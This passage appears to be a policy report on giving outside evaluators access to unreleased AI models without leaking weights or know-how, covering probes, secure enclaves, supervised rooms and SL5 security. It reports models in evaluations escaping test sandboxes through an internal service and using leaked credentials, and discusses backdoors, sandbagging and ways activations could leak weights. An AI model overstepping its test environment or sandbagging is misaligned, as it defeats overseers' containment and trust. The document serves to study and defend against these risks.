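| UK AI Security Institute's tests | No | No | Probably, if the developers had insisted on limits to internet use | No, but the developers would have known sooner |
| Hugging Face | Perhaps one step, in which the models used leaked Hugging Face credentials | Perhaps the same step | No, because OpenAI ran the tests itself | No, although faster reporting inside OpenAI might have |
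| Cathedral's intrusion | Unclear, because the reports don't explain how the agents got through the software | Unclear | Perhaps, if a check had found the weakness in the software | No, because Anthropic had already detected some of the activity |

Account controls would help most against people like the Discord group. For tests without safeguards, a developer also needs a network block that lets the test machines connect only to approved addresses. This would have contained the tests in Irregular's environment and limited what the models could do at the UK institute. The block needs as few exceptions as possible. OpenAI had cut its test machines off from the internet but let them use an internal service for installing software, and the models got out through that service.

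## Inspecting a model's internals without taking them away

Secure accounts and sealed test machines can prevent an audit from doing harm, but they don't ensure that its conclusions are correct. An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers may pass a dangerous model as safe. Access to the model's internals makes that mistake less likely, but it also brings the auditor closer to the weights and the developer's know-how.

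### What answers alone can miss

Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and an auditor testing a million a day would need 2.7 million years to try them all. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that prompting can't efficiently cover everything a user might type, and that it has proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

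A low score can also mislead. A model that does badly on a test of biological weapons knowledge may lack the knowledge, it may be refusing to answer, or the auditor may have asked in the wrong way. The model may even be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Reading the model's raw reasoning and testing a version without refusal training both help to tell these apart, but neither helps much if the reasoning leaves out the real explanation.

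The model's internal values give the auditor a different kind of evidence. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can collect activations while the model produces statements they know to be honest or dishonest, then look for a pattern that separates the two groups. The result is a *probe*, which can be as simple as this:

score = w · h + b

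h is the list of activations, w is a list of the same length that sets how much each activation counts, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high score on a new answer suggests dishonesty, even if the answer sounds convincing. Charnock's team notes that probes may also help to identify sandbagging. But a probe may have learned to recognise the topics of the dishonest examples rather than dishonesty, so an auditor has to test it on new examples.

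Auditors can also change the activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers to h can push a model towards caution or compliance. If an ability appears only after such a push, prompting missed it. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare testing without such methods to doing biology without a microscope.

Token probabilities mostly save auditors effort. If a harmful answer consists of four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 10 per cent, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. An auditor would need tens of thousands of requests to find it from answers alone. With token probabilities, the auditor can calculate the figure from a single request, but only for the exact wording they had in mind.

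Fine-tuning means training a model further on a fairly small set of examples. If fine-tuning on a few hundred cooperative answers removes a model's refusals and reveals advanced knowledge of weapons, the model almost certainly had that knowledge already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it. An auditor who finds this also learns what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Documents help the auditor decide where to look. A list of the dangerous topics in the training data suggests which abilities to test, and the developer's own results show whether the auditor has missed something. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock's team doubts that one kind of access can replace another. An auditor who has the full training data but can only send prompts will still struggle to detect a backdoor.

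### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each including everything in the one below. The gradients in the last row measure how much a small change in each internal number would change the model's output.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
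|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and answers, raw reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | Topics in and out of the training data, standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses, fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Internal testing methods, settings for tools | At least 20 business days |
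| AL3 (white-box) | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor sets, direct access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, safety datasets | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as when a release decision depends on the evaluation. In practice, developers have given less access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

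An auditor can work at any of these levels without receiving a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell call access "de facto white-box" when the auditor can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its parameters. Charnock's team considers AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today and thinks existing technical and legal safeguards can handle the remaining risk.

### How experts rate the risks

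A May 2026 RUSI study tried to work out which kinds of access carry which risks. It drew on three online workshops and individual consultations, involving 39 experts in total, some from leading AI developers. Google, which has an interest in the findings, supported the project. The study covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not regulators or law enforcement.

RUSI arranged its conclusions in a matrix of access types against risks. The table shows part of that matrix, and a dash means RUSI gave no rating.

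| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Read internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Change internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |

RUSI judged write access, the ability to change a model's internals, to be the riskiest overall because it lets an attacker tamper with the model's behaviour directly. It judged sending queries to be among the least risky, but rated the theft risk as medium because of distillation.

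The ratings are expert judgements of how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker, and RUSI calls them "indicative". "High" means that an attack would be much harder without the access, and "low" means that the access contributes little. The ratings don't measure how often attacks happen, so they can't be converted into a yearly chance of a leak. They also give no basis for assuming that "high" is a fixed multiple of "medium".

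Some of the high ratings also depend on how the developer provides the access. RUSI includes reading the weights themselves in its category of reading internals, and it rates the theft risk as high mainly because someone could copy them. An auditor who receives only the scores from a probe can't copy the weights. An auditor who fine-tunes a separate copy inside the developer's data centre can't tamper with the version that customers use. RUSI recommends isolated environments for fine-tuning and secure enclaves for work on weights.

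### Running the analysis on the developer's machines

The simplest alternative to handing over the weights is to move the auditor's program to the model:

1. The auditor writes a program, for example one that runs 10,000 prompts, takes the activations at layer 40 and applies a probe to them.
2. The developer checks the program, or accepts only programs built from approved operations.
3. The developer's machines run it beside the model.
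4. Software checks the size and type of the results, then sends them to the auditor.

Tlaie and Farrell point to NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which let researchers examine large models in this way.

How much can leak depends on what the auditor downloads. Suppose a trillion-parameter model has 100 layers, and each passes on 16,000 numbers per token at two bytes each. The activations for one token would take up 3.2 MB, compared with about two bytes for the token itself. After about 310 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the auditor would have downloaded as much data as the 1,000 GB of weights. A download limit high enough to allow this would also let an attacker who controlled the server smuggle out the whole model. The probe's scores for all 10,000 prompts, by contrast, would fit in 40 KB.

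Raw activations can also give weights away when nobody has tampered with the server. Much of a layer's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a grid of weights W to get a new list y:

y = Wx

An auditor who saw both x and y for 16,000 sufficiently different tokens could solve these equations for every number in W, apart from rounding errors. This would work on layers throughout the model, whereas Carlini's team needed a clever attack to recover just the last layer through a public interface. Charnock and colleagues also warn that activations and gradients could help an evaluator recover parameters. The safest interface therefore keeps raw activations on the developer's machines and releases only scores and summaries.

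The developer has to trust its own checks on the auditor's code, because a program that runs beside the weights is in an ideal position to steal them. The auditor has to reveal its testing method and trust the developer to run the code on the right model and return the true results. A fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file, could show whether the audited model is the one later released. But if the developer's machine calculates the fingerprint, the auditor has to trust that machine too.

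The main burden on the developer is the time its engineers spend building the interface and reviewing programs. Charnock's team expects these tasks to compete with the engineers' other work. The developer doesn't need a second secure site because the model stays on its usual hardware.

### Secure enclaves and proof of what is running

A secure enclave keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator, which can reduce the trust that each side has to place in the other. It also provides *attestation*, a signed report of what is running. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes how a remote user can check an enclave before sending it any data:

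1. The user's computer creates keys for the session and agrees on a shared secret with the enclave.
2. It asks the server's processor and graphics chip for a report on the hardware and the software environment.
3. The chips sign the report with keys that the manufacturer built into them.
4. The user's computer checks the signatures and confirms that the report matches what it expected, and only then sends encrypted data.

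In an audit, the developer can check the enclave before putting the weights in, and the auditor can check it before sending the test questions. Some AI chips support enclaves directly. In a joint paper, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs also describe linking a chip to an enclave on an ordinary processor.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that it is harmless. If both sides approve code that accidentally prints the weights, the enclave won't stop it. Both sides therefore have to trust whoever reviewed the code, and thorough reviews take a lot of work. NCC Group (2025) needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to examine Private AI Compute, a protected Google cloud service used by phone apps, and the review still excluded the AMD-based platform the service runs on.

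Both sides also have to trust the chips. In autumn 2025, university researchers published several physical attacks, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that place a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory. The attacks defeated protections from Intel and AMD. TEE.fail also recovered the keys that sign attestation reports, so an attacker could pass off an unprotected machine as a secure enclave. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed their products to stop such physical attacks.

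These attacks require physical access to the machine, so the risk depends on who hosts the enclave. If an agency hosts it, its staff might be able to extract the weights, whereas if the developer hosts it, only the auditor's questions and results are at risk, because the developer already has the weights. A developer worried about theft should therefore keep the enclave at a site that already holds a copy of the weights.

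### What the trials have shown

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect sensitive inputs, but said nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. They thought one alternative, computing on data while it stays encrypted, was far from ready for modern language models.

By then, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing private data, had run a small trial with Anthropic and the UK institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes it as a pilot on cloud infrastructure. The partners used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published years earlier, in place of a secret model, and part of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. The trial therefore tested the procedure, but with no real secrets to protect. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) adds that the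 Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online, had also used OpenMined's software.

A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own. OpenMined's software managed the submission and approval of each side's code and files, then ran the tests in enclaves on Google's cloud. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

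*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's account of the trial, presents double-blind testing mainly as a way to keep test questions from the developer, since a model that has already seen the questions may score too well. The trial is good evidence that a developer and an evaluator can both protect real secrets during a test, but weaker evidence about inspecting unreleased models, because Flash-Lite was a small model already on sale and the evaluators worked with its answers, not its activations. Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the weights didn't need a new host, but the evaluators had to trust Google not to attack its own machines.

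A double-blind test hides the prompts from the developer, which prevents it from watching for misuse and keeping a log as it can in ordinary remote use. A thief with an evaluator's login might therefore use the model unobserved. Having both sides approve a fixed program in advance reduces this risk but makes it harder for the evaluator to follow up a surprising answer with new questions.

The next step is to inspect internals inside an enclave. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design for this from Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Tlaie works. An auditor could capture activations and steer the model, while controls on outgoing data restrict and record what leaves the enclave. The design includes the kind of interface described above, which it needs because an enclave that releases raw activations would leak weights as easily as any other server.

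Developing these systems takes money and time. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year grant of $10,943,400 for OpenMined's work on them. Some of the obstacles OpenMined lists are mundane, such as getting through firewalls without weakening them and working with partners who update their software at different times. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of related work, focuses on how evaluators and developers negotiate the conditions of access. Shared standards could shorten those negotiations, and the US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on research that could inform voluntary standards.

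### Supervised rooms

Auditors can also travel to the developer and work in a guarded room, on a computer the developer supplies, without phones or an internet connection. Staff escort them in and out and check their notes before they leave. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies in other industries routinely use such rooms, escorts and background checks.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work to remote evaluation because it gives the developer the most control over access. But they think it is not feasible as a general rule for now, because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments may see foreign inspectors as intruders or spies. In the meantime, they recommend voluntary visits.

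A visitor with a notebook poses little threat to the weights, because copying 1,000 GB by hand at 1,000 bytes an hour would take about 114,000 years. The danger is that a visitor hides a storage device or leaves a listening device in the wall, so the developer has to search visitors and inspect the room. Auditors working on site could also overhear conversations in the building, a risk that remote access avoids.

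The auditors have to trust that the computer in the room shows them the real model. The developer could also use its check of their notes to remove embarrassing findings. The contract should let the developer remove only specified secrets and have a third party settle disputes.

Such visits take a lot of working time. Four auditors on site for 20 business days use 80 person-days, and one full-time escort adds another 20. That would be manageable for a major release, but hard to repeat for every internal version of a model.

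### Why know-how is harder to protect than weights

All three arrangements protect the weights better than they protect the developer's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A one-kilobyte description of a training method is a billionth of the size of a 1,000 GB model, so limits on outgoing data don't stop it from leaking.

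A RAND study lists 44 ways to steal know-how. Most also apply to model weights, but six are new, including drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, reading over a person's shoulder, and learning from former employees. The study drew on 20 experts, who rated spying through human contacts as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

An enclave can restrict what a program sends out, but an auditor who has learned a method from a developer's documents can still describe it to someone else. RAND gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a technique that made language models far more useful and would have been valuable to anyone who learned it before publication.

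RUSI's ratings fit this account, since they put the risk that someone could rebuild a model's abilities higher for access to training data than for reading internals. At AL3, the documents may therefore put the developer's know-how at greater risk than the white-box analysis does. Charnock's team points out that a developer worried about its methods can offer deeper access to the model and disclose less about it. But activations still reveal parts of the design, such as the number of layers and their width.

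Unreleased models may themselves reveal a developer's know-how. RAND warns that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants that can search the developer's code, may reveal secrets to staff who lack permission to see them. An outsider testing the same system could learn those secrets by asking. Before giving outsiders access to an internal model, the developer should disconnect it from company files and check whether it was trained on confidential code or documents.

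RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only part of the secret. RAND sets out five levels of protection for know-how, parallel to those for weights. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. The third adds formal access lists and separate confidentiality agreements for each compartment. The fifth includes on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. The experts agreed that compartments were essential but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the disruption.

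An audit could be compartmentalised so that one person examines how the developer filtered its training data while another runs probes on the model. Neither would learn the whole recipe, but contradictions between their findings would be harder to notice. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass one developer's methods to another. Separate teams for each developer would help, if the evaluator has enough qualified staff.

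An auditor can often check a developer's claim without learning the method behind it. If a developer says it removed instructions for making a particular pathogen from its training data, the auditor doesn't need to know how the filter works. The auditor could search for the pathogen on the developer's machines, read a sample of the matches there, and take away only the number of dangerous documents that remained. Charnock's team counts controlled searches of the training data among the fullest forms of disclosure.

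## How agencies, rival developers and auditors differ as recipients

Recipients differ in the access their task needs, how many people are involved, how attractive a target they are, how well they keep secrets, and what they could gain by misusing the access. An auditor checking whether training data mentions a pathogen may need only a number. A government agency may want to use the model in its daily work, and a rival developer may want the methods that the auditor's check keeps hidden.

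### Government agencies and their record of leaks

Agencies want unreleased models so they can test them and use them. Testing a model takes a small team, but the team often needs a version with weakened safeguards. Using the model for intelligence analysis, or to find flaws in government software, could involve thousands of staff, most of whom only need to send prompts.

Few private organisations protect secrets as well as government agencies do. Agencies investigate people before clearing them and employ counterintelligence officers to look for spies, and leakers risk years in prison. But more than a million Americans hold top-secret clearances, and foreign intelligence services have been trying to recruit such people for decades.

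In 2013, while working for a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. He had been a systems administrator, with access to far more files than most analysts, and the House Intelligence Committee later said he had removed 1.5 million documents. An administrator with similar access could copy a model's weights if the agency stored them on its own servers. Even if the agency used the model remotely, the administrator could take saved conversations and API keys.

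In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. The public still doesn't know how the group got them. The following April it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and within weeks the WannaCry attack had used it to lock more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix a month before the release, which protected everyone who had installed it, but no company could issue a fix for stolen weights. If an agency had only remote access to a model, thieves would have no weights to steal from it and publish, and the developer could cancel any stolen logins. Remote access wouldn't protect attack code that the agency wrote with the model's help, because that code would sit on the agency's own servers, as EternalBlue did.

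Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified documents with people he knew on Discord, first typing out their contents and later posting photographs. Supervisors had caught him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop, but he kept his access. He received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

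Remote access wouldn't stop someone like Teixeira from photographing a model's answers or asking it his friends' questions. The developer's log would give people outside his unit a chance to notice, which could help when his supervisors had failed to act. On a classified network, though, the developer may not be allowed to read the log.

### What testing agencies have received

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to RUSI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving AISI unusually deep access to test ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policies on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system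 that bans suspicious accounts.

That list doesn't include a copy of the weights, but AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Until OpenAI had fixed the flaws, a leak of those reports would have shown attackers the weaknesses in its defences.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Some covered leading models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part.

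Giving access to evaluators from other agencies may add more risk than giving it to CAISI's own staff, because each extra agency brings its own network and login system. Developers could reduce the risk by asking visiting evaluators to work on CAISI's machines.

Security clearances don't prevent operational mistakes. During AISI's tests in July 2026, models acted against outside systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, supported the work, help that a small private auditor would struggle to get.

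AISI can't compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Anthropic reportedly declined to give it Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September, although similar US organisations had access (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month, Kelly (2026) described reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By 11 October the White House had reportedly reversed a decision to block British testing (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

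An agency could gain a great deal by misusing its access. A testing team that learns how a model breaks into common software could pass the method to its own country's hackers instead of telling the software's maker. A government can also change the law to permit uses that the developer's contract forbids. If the agency has only remote access, the developer can at least refuse to allow those uses.

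### Rival developers

A rival developer is the recipient best able to benefit from what it learns. It already has what it needs to follow a leaked training recipe, and it can combine distillation with its own reinforcement learning. RUSI lists competitors among the main threats for stealing a model, rebuilding it from know-how and tampering with it.

It is also hard to tell a rival's intended use from misuse. Equal access would be meant to let the rival's researchers work as fast as the leader's. But those researchers build competing models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs for that. A developer that wants to give rivals equal access would have to drop this restriction or limit rivals to other work, such as safety research.

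In other respects, rivals compare well with other recipients. They already have valuable weights of their own, so a login to another developer's model makes them only slightly more attractive to spies. If two developers give each other access, each can also punish misuse by cutting the other off.

In a limited exchange in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) says it used a public API to test Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreaks, false answers, scheming, and conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models and would have interfered with the tests.

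All the models were already public, so the exchange put few secrets at risk. OpenAI's report prints passages of Opus 4's reasoning, which would help someone copy the model, but other customers could already train on Claude's answers if they broke Anthropic's terms. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. Anthropic left out o3-pro because the model didn't work with the API that Anthropic's testing tools best supported, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

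The tests produced useful findings about false answers. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more errors. But the companies' cooperation had limits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in the month the results came out because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude in building new GPT models.

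In April 2026, Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's launch partners access to its unreleased Mythos Preview model to repair software. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which both develop their own AI models. Repairing software is a narrower task than AI research and easier to monitor. Anthropic probably already stored copies of its other models' weights in both companies' clouds.

A rival developer that only wants to test a model's safety doesn't need an account. It could give its tests to an auditor, who would run them and return only the scores. The rival would then have none of the model's answers to train on, but it also couldn't follow up a surprising result with new questions.

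### Auditors

Auditors are usually small organisations, and most have little use for a training recipe because they don't build frontier models. They could still sell what they know, and their staff could take it to a new employer. The security problem is that a few of these organisations work for many of the leading developers.

METR is the best-documented example of an auditor, although *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says it has not meant to claim that it has audited anything. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. All except Amazon gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

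In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and to the raw reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. The companies that took part in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no such veto, though they could redact their own secrets or silently withdraw from the exercise.

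Other auditors have had less access. According to a reply to *Model access for third-parties*, Apollo Research did not have a version of Claude Fable 5 without the model's strict limits on AI research. In July, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks.

Some proposals would give auditors much more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that they examine a company's computing hardware, decision-making and security systems as well as its models. An auditor with that access would have files that could help a thief plan a break-in.

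METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how staff log in with hardware keys or similar devices and refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and the policy warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about topics where they may have inside knowledge.

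Even so, an attacker got around these defences the month after METR published that description. According to METR (2026), a researcher had put an AI-written app on a personal server, and a flaw silently disabled its login page. The attacker asked the AI agent running there for its API key, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive ones.

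At an assumed $25 per million tokens, ignoring the cost of prompts, $600,000 would buy 24 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Anthropic attributed a similar number of exchanges, over 23 million, to Moonshot between May and July 2026. Nothing suggests that this thief was copying a model, but someone who wanted to could have used the same key to do it. METR missed the theft partly because it was accustomed to heavy traffic and strange errors, and partly because the developer had supplied free credits with no way to set a spending limit. Developers that give auditors free use should add a spending limit, or at least an alert.

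In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive model answers, though it believes the attackers did not get them. By the end of July, METR had hired a security lead but was still planning to hire a full-time security engineer. That is a small security staff for an organisation trusted with several companies' best internal models.

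Sharing one auditor also changes how losses are distributed. Suppose four developers each hire a different auditor, and each auditor has a 2 per cent chance of a break-in each year. The chance that at least one developer is affected is 7.8 per cent. If all four share an auditor with the same risk, that chance falls to 2 per cent, but one break-in could affect all four at once. The average number of developers affected is 0.08 a year in both cases. In practice, a shared auditor would attract more attackers, but it could also spend four developers' fees on a single security team.

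Charnock and colleagues warn that, even without a break-in, an evaluator may carry know-how from one developer to another. A casual comparison may be enough to reveal sensitive information. METR tells staff not to say, for example, that one company has "nothing that comes close" to some ability, because a rival could infer the size of its own lead. METR's barriers between projects help, but an industry-wide report probably requires some people to see information from several companies.

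Shared test systems can also create unexpected links between developers. According to OpenAI, during AISI's July tests GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a credential for GitHub, a code-hosting site, that another developer's AI agent had left in public view. This didn't expose either model's weights, but an evaluator should remove what one developer's model leaves behind before another developer's model can find it.

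### Flaws that outsiders find

Supporters of wider access can reply that outsiders also improve security by finding flaws the developer has missed. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker, but it combined them with a way of hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

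CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped it understand the system, but it did this testing on the released version. Finding the flaws before release would have been better still, so the case supports giving capable testers more time. AISI's findings are harder to weigh because, although OpenAI improved its safeguards in response, it acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder for attackers to find without AISI's special access.

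Neither agency's published findings were about the systems that protect model weights. Outsiders can test many of those systems without access to a model, just as Cathedral's researchers broke into Anthropic's business systems and an independent researcher found METR's exposed database. METR has tested how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their internal AI agents. That work is closer to protecting the weights, but it requires the developer's cooperation.

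How much outsiders would have to improve security to offset the risk they add depends on what they can access. In the earlier example, where hackers had a 10 per cent yearly chance of stealing the weights, adding 50 reliable outsiders to 20 staff raised the total risk from 10.9 to 13.1 per cent. To cancel that increase, the outsiders' findings would have to cut the hackers' chance from 10 to about 7.7 per cent. Testers who use the model remotely add much less to the risk of weight theft, so a much smaller improvement would justify admitting them.

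### The recipients compared

The table assumes that each recipient uses the model remotely.

| | Government agencies | Rival developers | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access the task needs** | Reduced safeguards for testing; ordinary prompts for most other work | Ordinary prompts for research or repairs; scores alone for many safety tests | Reduced safeguards and raw reasoning; sometimes internals and documents |
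| **People involved** | Few for testing, possibly thousands for daily use | Few for testing, possibly thousands for research | Few |
| **Attractiveness as a target** | Very high already | High already, because of their own weights | Rises with each developer they work for |
| **Protection of secrets** | Clearances and counterintelligence, but serious past leaks | Probably strong against outsiders, but no protection against the rival itself | Careful procedures, but small security teams |
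| **Gain from misuse** | High, for hacking and surveillance | Highest, because they can build competing models | Low for the organisation, but staff could sell secrets or change employer |

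## What protection against hostile states requires, and who can still get in

Using a model remotely requires a connection between the developer's machines and the outside world. To protect a model against the most capable states, a developer may have to cut that connection, which would also shut out auditors and agencies that want only to use the model, not to obtain its weights.

In 2024, RAND outlined what SL5, the top level of its security scale, would require. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turned part of that outline into a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force updated the draft on 4 June. The draft's 43 controls cover only measures that developers must start years ahead, such as those for buildings,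 chips and staff vetting. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The draft is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. According to the draft, such a company would probably gain more from using its best model in-house than from selling access to it, so theGuidance is largely a standard for unreleased models.

### What SL5 demands

The draft starts with an air-gapped network, which has no link to the internet or any other outside network. Within it, isolated zones called Weight Enclaves hold the weights and the machines that train, run or study the model. Staff elsewhere on the network can query the model but can't access the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building, and staff have to carry full copies of the weights between enclaves on encrypted drives. That could rule out training one model across several sites, a problem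 Thiergart and colleagues leave open.

Every terminal on the network is in a Red Zone, a room that follows the US intelligence agencies' rules for handling their most sensitive material. The room has interlocking double doors, no wireless devices, no windows unless safety codes require them, and walls that block sound and radio signals. Spies can reconstruct data from the faint signals that computers give off, so the racks holding the weights need further shielding that cuts the power of those signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold.

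Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so an attacker who takes over the software can't remove the limit. The draft lets each developer set the limit. RAND suggested at most 50 GB a month from a fully isolated network, with several people approving each transfer. At that rate, the 1,000 GB of a trillion-parameter model would take 20 months to leak. It would take less than three months if a thief could compress the weights to 144 GB, the same proportion that Brown's team achieved with a small model. RAND advises developers setting such limits to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file.

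The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the developer interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. People at the third level must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth must also report travel. Those at the fifth, who look after the weights, accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether developers will need the government's help with it.

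Suitable chips take the longest to obtain. An SL5 chip has to hide its memory from the computer it is plugged into, run only signed code, and resist physical tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and NVIDIA doesn't claim that they stop physical attacks. Developers have to persuade chipmakers to add such features before a design is final. Developers must also inspect parts for tampering and counterfeits, check their suppliers' suppliers, and encrypt traffic between sites with two devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

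The experts RAND consulted disagreed more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They argued most over the measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most.

### Which requirements keep people out

Most of the draft's controls don't affect who may use a model. The table sorts all 43 by their main effect. The counts are approximate, since some controls could go in more than one row.

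| Main effect | Examples | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people can touch the weights | Weight Enclaves, two-person approval, signed code only, chips that hide their memory from administrators | 6 |
| Fewer people can use the model | No outside network connections, vetting, escorts for anyone below the top level | 5 |
| Neither | Shielding, encryption, inspection of parts, screening of incoming data, limits on outgoing data | 32 |

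From SL3 upwards, RAND's benchmark allows at most 20 people to have the ability to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them through an interface that limits its output. It allows no outside service to access the weights, so a developer that gives an agency a copy departs from the benchmark at SL3, two levels below SL5.

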